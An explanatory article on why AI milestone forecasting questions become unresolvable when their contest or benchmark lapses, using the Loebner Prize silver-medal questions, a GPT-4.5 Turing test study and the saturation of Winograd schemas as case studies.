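# AI milestone questions that cannot be resolved because their test or institution has gone

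## How an AI milestone question is written and settled

An AI milestone question is a forecasting question about whether, or when, artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of performance. Websites such as Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi publish these questions, collect forecasts or bets from the public, and compare them with the outcome. This requires an outcome everyone can agree on, so question writers often define the milestone by a particular contest, test, scoreboard or organisation. Some of these have since closed, changed their rules, or become so easy for current systems that a pass means little. A question that depends on one of them may then be impossible to settle.

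In an invented but typical case, a translators' society holds a yearly contest, the Alder Cup, in which entrants translate a sealed text and a jury ranks the translations blind. In 2024 a Metaculus user who wants to know how soon machines will match the best human translators drafts the question "When will a computer program win the Alder Cup?"

That sentence is the headline. The author writes some background under it, then the resolution criteria, which are the conditions that decide how the question settles. They might read: "This question resolves as the date on which the society announces that a computer program has won first prize, according to the society's results page." The results page is the resolution source, meaning the contest, benchmark, scoreboard, publication or person that the criteria rely on for the answer. Metaculus' *Question Template* also has places for a secondary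 source, fine print and a log of later changes.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* calls the criteria the "backbone" of a question. If the background or any other part of the page conflicts with them, administrators go by the criteria. A mismatch with the headline does more damage, because readers see the headline first. If the Alder Cup criteria counted only programs that worked without a human editor, a forecaster who read only the headline would be forecasting a different event.

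Volunteer moderators review the draft, and the question opens if they approve it. After that, Metaculus strongly discourages edits because people have already forecast on the old wording. The question's author also sets a closing date, such as 31 December 2040, after which nobody can update a forecast, and a resolution date, which is often a guess at when the answer will be known. While the question is open, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates and revises as news arrives. Metaculus combines these forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

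Suppose a program wins in October 2031. The society updates its results page, and a Metaculus administrator reads it and enters the date. The question then closes early, and the platform scores the forecasters. Only administrators, not the question's author or the moderators, may settle a public question. For the few questions it thinks most important, Metaculus appoints a resolution council, a named person or group with authority to settle the question by judgement.

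Real questions can also be settled without difficulty. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), a Metaculus question, asked about the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for secondary-school students. It opened on 13 September 2022 and was due to close on 31 December 2079. Metaculus settled it with an answer of 3 February 2025, about ten months earlier than the 41 forecasters' combined estimate of 28 November 2025.

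### Yes/no, number and date questions

The Alder Cup question is a date question, so forecasters predict when a computer program will win. The author could instead have written a yes/no question, which fixes a deadline and takes a single probability as the answer, as in "Will a computer program win the Alder Cup before January 1, 2031?" In a number question, the day or period is fixed and forecasters estimate a quantity, such as the highest jury score that any program will receive in the 2030 contest.

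Metaculus has settled yes/no, number and date questions. A question on whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021 resolved as No. One on average weekly jobless claims in July 2021 resolved as 395 thousand, the figure in the official data. One on the next international health emergency resolved as 23 July 2022, the day the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it. The answer to a number or date question can also fall outside the question's range. A question about the first flight of SpaceX's Super Heavy booster resolved as "later than March 29, 2022" because the booster had not flown by that date, the last on the question's scale.

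When a question's source stops working, the effect depends on the question's form. If nobody has recorded the event by the deadline, the answer to a yes/no question looks like No, even if the reason is that the contest closed. A date question with an open upper end can similarly default to "later than the last date". A question that asks for a number has no default, so without a reported value there is no answer to enter.

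### Why authors choose named tests

Many AI questions rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare systems. Contests serve a similar purpose, with the advantage that people have often taken the same test.

Benchmarks are attractive because they give a milestone question a definite answer. Metaculus asks question writers to apply the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. To pass, a question must be one that a genuine clairvoyant could answer definitely by looking into the future. Metaculus lists "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" among the questions that struggle to pass. A clairvoyant would first have to decide what a goal is. "Will a program score 90% on this benchmark?" avoids this problem, and forecasters who disagree can look up the public score.

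Questions about named tests are also quick to settle. Metaculus rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to settle, unless it judges the question important enough. That limit is tight. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert forecaster settle 100 questions by hand, with AI assistance and careful checking, which took 13 minutes per question on average and up to 55 for the slowest. Checking a results page takes a minute or two, while having a panel judge whether a system "really understands" a text would take far longer than the limit allows.

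A test is a convenient way to settle a question, but it only stands in for what the question writer cares about. Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, calls a question misaligned when its literal terms diverge from its intent. On this account, a proxy is fine as long as it closely tracks the thing it stands in for, though it is hard to know whether it still will in ten years.

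### What the source says and what is true

An author who writes "according to the society's results page" may want to know what the society will announce, but more likely wants to know whether a program has translated better than the humans, and cites the page as the most convenient evidence. While the page is up and accurate, both readings give the same answer, so nobody notices that the wording is ambiguous.

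Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, moderators are supposed to check whether the author wants to forecast the named source more than the "true answer". In the checklist's examples, "When will the WHO announce that the COVID-19 pandemic has ended?" is about the behaviour of the WHO, while "Will 2021 be the hottest year on record according to NASA?" is about the temperature, even though it names NASA, which is a good way of finding it out. Metaculus assumes that a question tracks the truth unless the author specifically stresses otherwise.

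Metaculus says that if administrators judge a source "defunct, obsolete, or inadequate", they will try to replace it with a functional equivalent, another source that measures the same thing closely enough. Because of this default, an author who wants only the named source has to say so, for example by stating that the question tracks this organisation's publications regardless of anyone else's.

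Other platforms have settled questions by the source named in the rules. Gil describes a contract on the betting site Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch happened, but the rules named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation, and the department declined to comment on the specifics because it considered them a matter of national security. Tradesports settled the contract as No, so people who had correctly bet on a launch lost their money. Gil points out that the forecasts had probably still been useful, since people seem to have bet as if a launch would be confirmed.

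In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced models that had each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) calls "just enough for a gold medal". Several platforms had open questions on this milestone, but they relied on very different sources to settle them. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* required verification from the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI systems, and from the trading firm XTX Markets. Polymarket's question, which the data site Struct reproduces, resolved to Yes only if the Grand Challenge or a separate prize, the Artificial Intelligence Math Olympiad, showed that an AI had won "the challenge/prize". In the last trades Struct lists, a Yes share, worth a dollar if correct, sold for a tenth of a cent. That price isn't the formal settlement,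 but traders were evidently sure that the two gold-level scores would not count.

On Manifold, where people bet with play money, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would resolve as Yes if either Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers who had publicly disagreed about the odds, acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Christiano did, and it resolved as Yes. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had seen a danger in relying on fixed conditions instead. The Grand Challenge called for the winning program to be open source before the olympiad began, and he described this as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop a true proposition from being judged true.

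Both approaches have drawbacks. Two named people can change their minds, fall out or become unreachable, and traders then have to predict their judgement as well as the progress of AI. Kalshi and Polymarket chose more impersonal bodies, but someone who read only the headline would have had little idea how much depended on them.

### Four ways to lose a source

In the olympiad case the contest itself was in good health. The harder cases begin with a lapse, which is the end of a resolution source, or a change in it, that stops it giving the answer the question needs. For AI milestones there are four kinds:

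- The contest stops, and nobody can win it any more.
- Every leading system passes the test, so that scores crowd together near the maximum and no longer tell the systems apart, a state known as saturation.
- The publisher closes or withdraws the results, and outsiders can no longer see who scored what.
- The organisation changes its definitions, so that a figure under the old name measures something new.

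Saturation and a change of definition are easier to miss than a cancelled contest or a missing web page, because the test's page is still there with a recent number on it, and an administrator in a hurry may well use that number. Saturation is harmless to some questions. If the Alder Cup question is only about the date of the first win, it makes no difference that every program wins afterwards. Saturation does matter if the question needs the contest to rank programs, or if organisers lose interest in running a test that every program passes.

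When a lapse leaves no way to settle a question, Metaculus has two unscored outcomes, Ambiguous where the facts are unclear and Annulled where they are clear but the question failed to provide for them. Bosse and colleagues put the historical share of Metaculus questions that end in annulment at about 8%, without a breakdown by cause. In their own hand-checked sample of 100 questions, three deserved annulment, all because the data source was unavailable. A US government shutdown had halted the collection of one set of figures, and in the other two cases the named sources did not publish the required data at all. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but an AI system had written these questions to settle within about three months, and sources failed even in that time.

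AI milestone questions often run for decades. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal*, another question about the mathematical olympiad, opened in March 2021 with a closing date of 1 January 2100. Gil explains that such questions are the most at risk because the world has more time to change until the question no longer makes sense. A media outlet can cease to exist. An organisation can replace its leadership or its method, and its reports then drift away from what the question's author had in mind. Metaculus makes a similar point about unstated assumptions, such as that a data source will keep the same methodology or that an organisation will go on providing information.

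The risk that a question loses its source depends on how long the milestone takes to arrive, whatever the question's closing date. The informatics question could have stayed open until 2079, but it needed its source for less than two and a half years. In a rough model, a source lapses at a constant rate of *p* per year and the milestone arrives, independently, at a constant rate of *q*, so the chance that the source lapses first is *p*/(*p* + *q*). The lapse rate here is 5% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the milestone arrives at a rate of 45% a year, an average wait of a little over two years, the source lapses first in one case out of ten. If the average wait is twenty years, it lapses first in half of cases.

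The weakest assumption here is that a milestone's arrival and the loss of its source are independent. The progress that brings an AI milestone closer also saturates older benchmarks and gives organisers a reason to rewrite their rules or stop. When a distant milestone is tied to an easy test, the source is therefore likely to lapse sooner than its past record suggests.

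## When the named contest has stopped: the Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for the most human-like chatbot. Hugh Loebner, an American inventor, set it up in 1990, and it ran from 1991 to 2019. Three Metaculus questions depended on its silver medal, which no program ever won. One of the questions opened two years after the last contest.

### Judges, medals and minutes

Loebner modelled the contest on the Turing test, which Alan Turing described in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine without knowing which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the person.

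Every year the organisers gave a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars to the program that the judges ranked highest. According to the contest's home page, *The Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence*, the winner only had to be better than that year's other entries, so every contest had a winner. The silver and gold medals were one-time prizes with an absolute standard. Silver, worth $25,000, was for the first program to pass as human in typed conversation. Gold, worth $100,000, was for one that could also handle pictures and sound, and Loebner planned to end the contest once somebody won it.

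*Loebner Prize* (2011), a page by that year's host, the University of Exeter, describes a typical final. The four judges included a professor of artificial intelligence and a *New Scientist* correspondent. In each of four rounds, every judge questioned one program and one human volunteer, then decided which was the computer. No program fooled a judge, so the silver medal was not awarded, and a program called Rosette won the bronze.

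The time a judge had for questioning changed repeatedly:

| Contest | Time for questioning |
|---|---|
| 1991 | About 7 minutes with each program or person |
| 2003 | 5 minutes with each program or person |
| 2004–2007 | 20 minutes or more with each pair |
| 2008–2009 | 5 minutes with both at once |
| 2010–2018 | 25 minutes with both at once |
| 2019 | No rounds of this kind |

The pass mark for silver was steadier. TechNewsWorld reported that the silver medal in the 2008 final would go to a program that fooled half the judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a May 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, gives the same mark for 2018, when a program had to fool the judges for five times as long.

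Outsiders could easily get the rule wrong. The BBC (2015) said in its live coverage that a program that fooled half the judges would win $100,000 and end the contest, which seems to combine the pass mark for silver with the prize for gold. TechNewsWorld also gave 30% of judges as the mark for "passing the Turing test", a lower figure that comes from a prediction by Turing. The 2008 winner, Elbot, convinced a quarter of its judges, just short of that mark and only halfway to silver.

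### Shieber's criticism

The design had critics from the start. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, refereed the first contest at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), he argued that the contest had no clear purpose and that its rules prevented any useful result.

The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass as human in open conversation, so they limited each one to a single topic and told judges not to use "trickery or guile". The winning programmer, Joseph Weintraub, chose "whimsical conversation" as the topic. His program mostly produced non sequiturs, which seemed natural in a whimsical partner. When Shieber asked him how he would have exposed it, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules forbade.

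In 1991, five of the ten judges rated Weintraub's program as human, a share that would later count for silver. The program relied on tricks from the 1960s. A pass mark therefore means little without knowing the conditions, such as the topics and time allowed and what the judges may try.

Shieber also thought the prize came far too early. He compared it to a yearly prize for human-powered flight in Leonardo da Vinci's day, which someone would have won with springs on his shoes, and then with bigger springs. Researchers who wanted to make real progress had little reason to enter, and Shieber noted how few did. This matters for a forecasting question because, if the people who build the strongest systems stay away, the medal can go unclaimed long after a machine could have won it.

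### How the contest ended

The contest depended heavily on Loebner. His company, Crown Industries, paid for it, and in 2004 and 2005 he held it in his New York apartment. Stern (2005) gave the address in *It's That Time of Year Again* and wondered whether it was somebody's home. In 2014 the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), a British learned society, took over organising the contest and moved it to Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Loebner died in December 2016. AISB ran the contest twice more in its old form, in 2017 and September 2018.

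The next year an organiser who signed as Andrew posted *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019) on a forum for chatbot developers. He called the traditional contest "unsustainable" because it now needed sponsors, and Bletchley Park attracted too little public attention to bring them in. The prize would become part of an exhibition. Developers could arrange their own classic round against human volunteers, but the organisers would give no money or medals. One reader asked whether this meant that nobody would ever win Loebner's solid gold medal.

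The exhibition took place at Swansea University in September 2019. Members of the public, including schoolchildren, chatted with 17 programs over four days and voted for their favourites. They knew they were talking to programs, and there were no human competitors. No program could fool half the judges under these conditions, so the silver medal became impossible to win a year before the contest ended.

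There was no contest in 2020 or later, and by the end of 2020 the press was calling the prize defunct. AISB appears never to have announced that the contest had ended. The last post under the society's Loebner heading, dated 15 September 2019 in AISB's *Loebner Prize Archives* (2019), marks the fifth win for Steve Worswick's chatbot Mitsuku and does not mention the contest's future. The closest thing to a closure notice is the forum post, which its author described as informal and non-binding.

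### Three questions about the silver medal

Metaculus opened the question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* on 24 September 2021, and only five people forecast on it. Their combined median was July 2031, and the middle 50% of their combined forecast ran from May 2026 to June 2037.

Both ends of that forecast are odd. The five forecasters put 10.4% on a date before 20 October 2021, which would have required AISB to revive the contest and find a silver-medal program within 26 days. They put only 0.5% on a date after 2100, the only part of the scale that could cover the medal never being awarded. This is weak evidence of what they believed, since five people may have drawn their curves carelessly, but the forecast would be surprising if any of them had known that the contest had stopped. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous on 14 March 2025, although it was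 fairly clear by then that the contest had stopped, since it had not run for more than five years.

The second question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, is much older. It is number 73 on a site whose numbering had passed 4,000 by 2020, so its author almost certainly wrote it while the contest was still running. By December 2024 it had 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%, and it had closed to new forecasts and was waiting for an administrator to resolve it. It is unclear whether Metaculus has since done so, and with what answer.

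These two forecasts are inconsistent. The five forecasters on the medal question gave about a one-in-four chance of an award by the middle of 2026, while the 791 gave 60% for a pass by 2026. Most of the 791 probably read "passed" as a statement about what AI could do, rather than expecting AISB to bring back the contest within a year and award a medal. Under that reading, someone has to decide which test counts in place of the contest. If the question requires the medal itself, the answer is No, regardless of how good chatbots became.

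The third question, Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020), builds on the second. It asks how long after that pass somebody will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Its 41 forecasters expected about 1.3 years. The question closes in 2030 and need not be settled until 2075, but the count can't begin until a program passes the silver test. Because the answer is a number, the question has no default answer if that never happens.

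### Whether the GPT-4.5 study can stand in

Metaculus tries to replace a lapsed source with a functional equivalent, and for the silver test the obvious candidate is a study of GPT-4.5, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four asking questions and four answering them. In each round the questioner questioned a person and a program on a split screen and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person.

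Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts. The shorter one gave some background information and told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the questioner that it was human. The longer one added the persona of a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With the persona, questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without it, the rates were 36% and 38%.

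The two baselines were GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, which scored 21% with the short prompt, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which scored 23%. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that their questioners could tell a weak program from a person, since a score near 50% might otherwise mean that the questioners were guessing.

They also ran a longer version with 205 Prolific workers and a fixed 15 minutes per round. By then OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5, which scored 59% with the persona prompt. LLaMa scored 56% and ELIZA 17%.

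In the table, the last silver rules are those of the 2018 contest:

| | Silver medal, 2018 | GPT-4.5 study |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Judge questions a program and a person at once | The same |
| Time | 25 minutes | 5 minutes (15 in the version with GPT-5) |
| Judges | Four, in most years academics, journalists or writers | 126 students and 158 online workers |
| Verdicts per program | 4 | 254 for GPT-4.5 with the persona |
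| Pass mark | Fool at least half the judges | Score not significantly below 50% |
| Who takes part | Developers enter programs, and organisers choose four finalists with 20 set questions | Researchers choose the models and prompts |

The study's set-up matches the Loebner Prize's, and its sample is far better. The persona prompt is not a reason to reject the study, because Loebner entrants had always written characters for their programs. One 1991 entry posed as a seven-year-old.

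The difference in pass marks is small but could matter. Among the students, LLaMa with its persona scored 45%. Jones and Bergen count that as a pass because it was not significantly below 50%, but a program that fooled 45% of Loebner judges would not have won the silver medal. GPT-4.5 cleared both marks in both groups, with 69% among students and 76% among Prolific workers.

Time and judges are the main obstacles. The 15-minute version partly answers the objection about time, but it is still ten minutes short, and because it used a different model, nobody can say how much of the drop from 73% to 59% came from the extra time. The judges are harder to match. LLaMa scored 20 points higher with Prolific workers than with students, so changing the questioners was enough to move it past 50%. About 61% of the conversations included small talk. Questioners did best when they typed something bizarre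 or tried to override the model's instructions, but few tried either. Loebner judges had 25 minutes to find a weakness and keep testing it. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that experts in AI or psychology, or people with money at stake, might do better.

ELIZA's score gives a rough idea of how large the gap is. Suppose a program fools each of four judges independently with probability *p*. It wins silver if it fools at least two, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³. At GPT-4.5's 73%, the chance of silver is 94%. At 50%, where judges can't tell program from person at all, it is 69%, which supports the LessWrong post's concern that even a perfect chatbot would sometimes lose. At ELIZA's 23%, the chance of silver is also 23%. From 2011 to 2018, about four finalists a year faced the Loebner judges, roughly 32 attempts, and none won silver. If each had been as convincing as ELIZA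 was in the study, the chance of 32 failures would be about one in 4,000.

So the Loebner judges were much harder to fool, though their skill and the extra time may not be the only reasons. Some of the study's participants chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI. Few judges in 2011 would have had that expectation. Jones and Bergen point out that results may shift quickly as people's ideas about machines change, so even an exact copy of the 2018 rules would be a different test today.

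Whether the study is a fair replacement depends on which year's rules the word "silver" refers to. The 2008 and 2009 rules allowed five minutes for both conversations and set a pass mark of half. The study closely matches those rules, and GPT-4.5 passed comfortably. Under the rules from 2010 to 2018, the last in force, the study is good evidence that machines had come much closer to passing, but it does not show a pass. Forecasters seem to have agreed. Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) does not mention a contest in its title, and in October 2025, months after the GPT-4.5 result became public, its 175 forecasters still predicted May 2029.

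The study cannot help resolve the question that opened in 2021, whose headline was about when the Loebner Prize would award a medal. Awarding a medal is an act by an organisation, like the WHO's announcement about the pandemic, and a study cannot replace it. The older question and the one about AGI depend on a test being passed, so a substitute is at least possible. For the AGI question, however, even an accepted substitute leaves the problem of which date to use. Jones and Bergen first released the five-minute results in March 2025 and published the full paper in May 2026, about 14 months later. That gap is almost as long as the forecasters' whole estimate of 1.3 years, or about 16 months.

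### Checks that would have exposed the problem in 2021

Someone drafting the medal question in September 2021 could have found the fault within Metaculus' 15-minute limit for settling a question. These checks would have been enough:

1. Find the date of the last contest on the organiser's own site. AISB's latest Loebner news was two years old. On its own this is not conclusive, since many events paused during the pandemic and later came back.
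2. Look for the particular prize, and not just the contest that bears its name. The organiser's forum post had ruled out medals for classic rounds in 2019, before the pandemic, and the format that year had no human competitors for a program to beat.
3. Find out who pays. Loebner had been dead for nearly five years, and the organiser had said that sponsors were essential and impossible to find.
4. Ask who would enter. The same post complained of "the same few entrants and technologies". A question about the silver medal needed the owner of a far stronger system to take an interest in a hobbyists' contest.
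5. Work out what an administrator would enter if the contest never came back. On this question's scale the only possible answer was "later than 2100", which nobody could confirm for 79 years.

The first two checks would also have helped the older question, even though the contest was still running when that question opened. An administrator who repeated them each autumn would have noticed the change of format in 2019, more than six years before the start of 2026, and would have had time to tell forecasters what would count as a pass.

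## When every system passes the test: Winograd schemas

The Winograd Schema Challenge was both a test of whether a computer program can tell what a pronoun refers to and a contest using that test. The contest was held only once, in 2016, and the programs did little better than guessing. By the end of 2019, language models had scored above 90% on the test. Metaculus could not resolve a question about the contest, but many questions about the test would still have been resolvable after scores on it saturated.

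### A trophy and a suitcase

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd schema test in 2011. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two that change what a pronoun refers to. In one of his examples, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large," readers see at once that "it" means the trophy. If "large" is replaced with "small", "it" means the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who included such a pair in his 1972 thesis.

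The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random and gives the program two possible answers. The pairing blocks simple shortcuts. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will be right on one sentence and wrong on the other, so it should score about 50%.

The test's developers also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. A sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant is unsuitable because pills can't be pregnant. One about a racecar that passed a school bus because "it" was going so fast also fails, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. The developers thought the remaining pairs would require common sense, such as knowing that an object must be smaller than its container.

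Levesque meant the test to replace the Turing test. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, complained that the Loebner Prize had encouraged chatbots capable only of shallow conversation. They also pointed to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that in 2014 convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Answers on the Winograd test are either right or wrong, so a program cannot pass by fooling a judge.

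### One contest, two best scores

In July 2014 Nuance Communications, a speech-recognition company, agreed to sponsor a contest with a top prize of $25,000. The organisers planned two rounds. Winograd schemas are hard to write, and Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, so the first round used passages with ambiguous pronouns, mostly from books. Only programs that scored 90% would go on to the schemas.

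After two postponements, the first round took place in New York in July 2016, with 60 questions and six programs from four teams. Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that guessing would have scored about 44%, because some questions had more than two possible answers. People scored a little over 90%.

*The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports the organisers' results, which contain two best scores. On the day, one program from Cyprus and one from China tied for the best score, with 29 out of 60, or 48%. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had disrupted the Chinese team's programs, and two of them scored 35, or 58%, on corrected files. The organisers have since quoted the higher figure. A forecasting question about the best score in 2016 would therefore have had two defensible answers, ten percentage points apart, even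 though the contest had gone ahead as planned.

The Winograd Schema Challenge ran only once. Its Winograd schemas were in the second round, which the organisers didn't hold because no program qualified.

Some of the most likely winners did not enter the 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge. Artificial Detective's *Winograd Schema Challenge 2016 results* (2019), by Patrick Dhondt, who entered his own program, reports that the organisers announced changes to the rules and format three weeks before the postal entry deadline, and several people dropped out. It also reports that American universities that had claimed scores above 70% on Winograd schemas did not enter. Dhondt was less surprised that Google and IBM were absent, since a winner had to publish its methods and the press would treat anything below human level as a failure.

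The organisers scheduled a second contest for February 2018 in New Orleans but cancelled it because too few people wanted to enter. Nuance then withdrew, along with its prize. The contest's website, Commonsense Reasoning, describes the 2018 contest as "offered", which could be misread to mean that it happened. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, by the developers Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, states more clearly that the contest ran once and that there is no longer a cash prize for any achievement.

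### Metaculus question 644

On 16 June 2018, four months after the second contest should have taken place, a Metaculus user opened a question about the next one. *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema AI challenge* (Anthony, 2018) attracted 77 forecasters, whose community prediction was 88.7%. The question closed on 1 May 2020, and Metaculus resolved it as Ambiguous on 31 December.

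The organisers, Morgenstern and colleagues, had written in their published plan that they would delay the first contest if nobody entered, and that they had not yet decided how often to hold later ones. Nothing committed them to a contest in 2019 or 2020.

The forecast was 30 points above the best score from 2016. Forecasters were probably following research papers, where the best score on the original schemas rose from about 64% in June 2018 to 90% in November 2019. If so, they were right about the technology and either didn't know the contest had stopped or expected Metaculus to use a published score instead.

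A published score would have been a poor substitute for the contest, because there were too many to choose from. By the time the question closed, the best results were 90.1% on the original schemas, 90.0% on book passages like those in the 2016 contest, and 84.6% on WinoGrande, a harder successor. The best result on the version of the schemas in GLUE, a collection of language tests, was 94.5%. Choosing one score afterwards would have largely decided which forecasters did well. The scores also came from researchers testing their own systems, often on public questions, whereas the contest used unseen ones. Metaculus was right not to score the forecasts. Under its definitions of the two unscored outcomes, though, Annulled would fit the headline better than Ambiguous, because it is clear that no contest took place.

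The contest stopped while the test was still hard, so the question would have been unresolvable even if language models had never improved.

### How language models passed the test

In 2018 BERT, a language model from Google, did no better on GLUE's version of the schemas than a program that always gives the most common answer. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan and colleagues raised the score on the original 273 sentences to 72.5% by training BERT further on similar problems. In November *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras et al., 2019) reported 90.1%, using tens of thousands of new training problems and RoBERTa, a stronger variant of BERT.

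RoBERTa's score of 90.1% represents 246 correct answers out of 273, the minimum needed to pass at 90%. One more mistake would have lowered its score to 89.7%.

The test's developers had expected the paired sentences to defeat clever tricks with words. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020), whose co-authors include Davis and Morgenstern, conceded that this prediction had "been falsified". *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the test had been easy for people and easy to mark, as planned, but had not adequately tested common sense.

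Some researchers predicted this in 2011. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, said a smart graduate student could probably crack the test.

The developers' verdict on common sense was about the models of 2022, which are now far out of date, but it still illustrates a problem with relying on milestone questions. A question about a 90% score would have resolved in 2019, even though the test's designers argued that the ability they cared about had not arrived.

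### WinoGrande and its filter

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted to know whether the high scores came from common sense or from accidental clues in the questions. They suspected that people who write many test questions repeat patterns without noticing, and that a language model can learn those patterns.

They paid online workers to write about 77,000 new questions in pairs, and other workers to check them, which left about 53,000. Then they filtered out the easy ones with a procedure called AfLite:

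1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and then discard those questions.
2. Use RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Train 64 simple statistical models to guess the answers from the embeddings alone. Each one learns from a different random set of 10,000 questions and guesses the rest.
4. Find the questions that at least 75% of the guesses got right, and remove the 500 easiest.
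5. Repeat until a round removes fewer than 500.

If such a simple model can guess the answer, the question probably contains a superficial clue. The filter removed one pair about William, who could climb only beginner walls, and Jason, who climbed advanced ones. The question was which of them was "weak" or "strong", and matching the negative word to the negative description is enough to answer it. About a quarter of the questions, 12,282, remained after filtering. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test portion, compared with 94.0% for people.

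The filter often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the surviving questions had no twin, although the twin had blocked shortcuts in the original test. They also found questions that were badly written or contained their own answer. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question was which of the two was square.

WinoGrande remained hard for about two years. The scores below are from the results that Kocijan and colleagues collected:

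| System | Year | Original 273 sentences | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 2019 | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3, without special training | 2020 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| T5, trained on WinoGrande | 2020 | Not reported | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 2020 | Not reported | 89.4% |
| UNICORN | 2021 | Not reported | 91.3% |

### What saturation does to three forms of question

The question "When will a system first score 90%?" resolves normally, because a system reaches that score before the test becomes useless. For the original schemas, the answer is November 2019. Metaculus' long-running question on artificial general intelligence includes a Winograd score as one of its conditions, and that condition is no harder to judge now that systems have saturated the test.

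If the author had written only "Winograd schemas", an administrator could have entered 2019 for the original set or 2021 for WinoGrande. A threshold very close to 100% may also be unreachable for reasons unrelated to AI. If some questions are faulty, even a perfect reasoner will sometimes disagree with the answer key, and people scored only 94% on WinoGrande.

A yes/no question with a threshold can also resolve normally and be informative. Metaculus' *By May 2020, will a single language model obtain an average score* (2019) asked whether a model would reach 90% on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE that also contains Winograd schemas. The community prediction was 85%, but the question resolved No. Models could still fall short of the threshold, so the result showed forecasters that they had been too optimistic.

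Questions such as "What will the best score be in 2030?" also resolve, but the answer is not very informative once a test is saturated. Metaculus' *What will the highest Exact Match rate of the best-performing model* (2021) was about scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test, as of January 2022. The community prediction was 91.1%, and the result was 90.9%. The question worked as intended, but the scores had little room left to rise.

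Forecasts for longer periods show the problem more clearly. Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on the hard part of QuALITY, another reading test, to be 96.9% by 2030 and 99.1% by 2040. Chance alone can produce a difference as large as that 2.2-point gain over a decade. On WinoGrande's 1,267 validation questions, for example, a system that is right 90% of the time can easily score 1.7 points higher or lower by luck. A forecaster could do well on such a question by predicting a score slightly under the maximum, without knowing anything else about AI.

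**"What will be the highest score published during 2030?"** Answering this requires someone to run the test again and publish the result, and saturation removes the reason to do so. Most researchers already stopped reporting scores on the original schemas once WinoGrande was available, even though Kocijan and colleagues considered the smaller sets better made. The table has no score on the original schemas for any of the three systems after GPT-3.

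The second and third forms can differ by one phrase. If nobody runs the test again, "the best score published by the end of 2030" still has an answer, because the 2019 record counts, but "the best score published in 2030" does not. A yes/no version, such as "Will a model released in 2030 score above 95%?", could default to No even if any model released that year would have passed.

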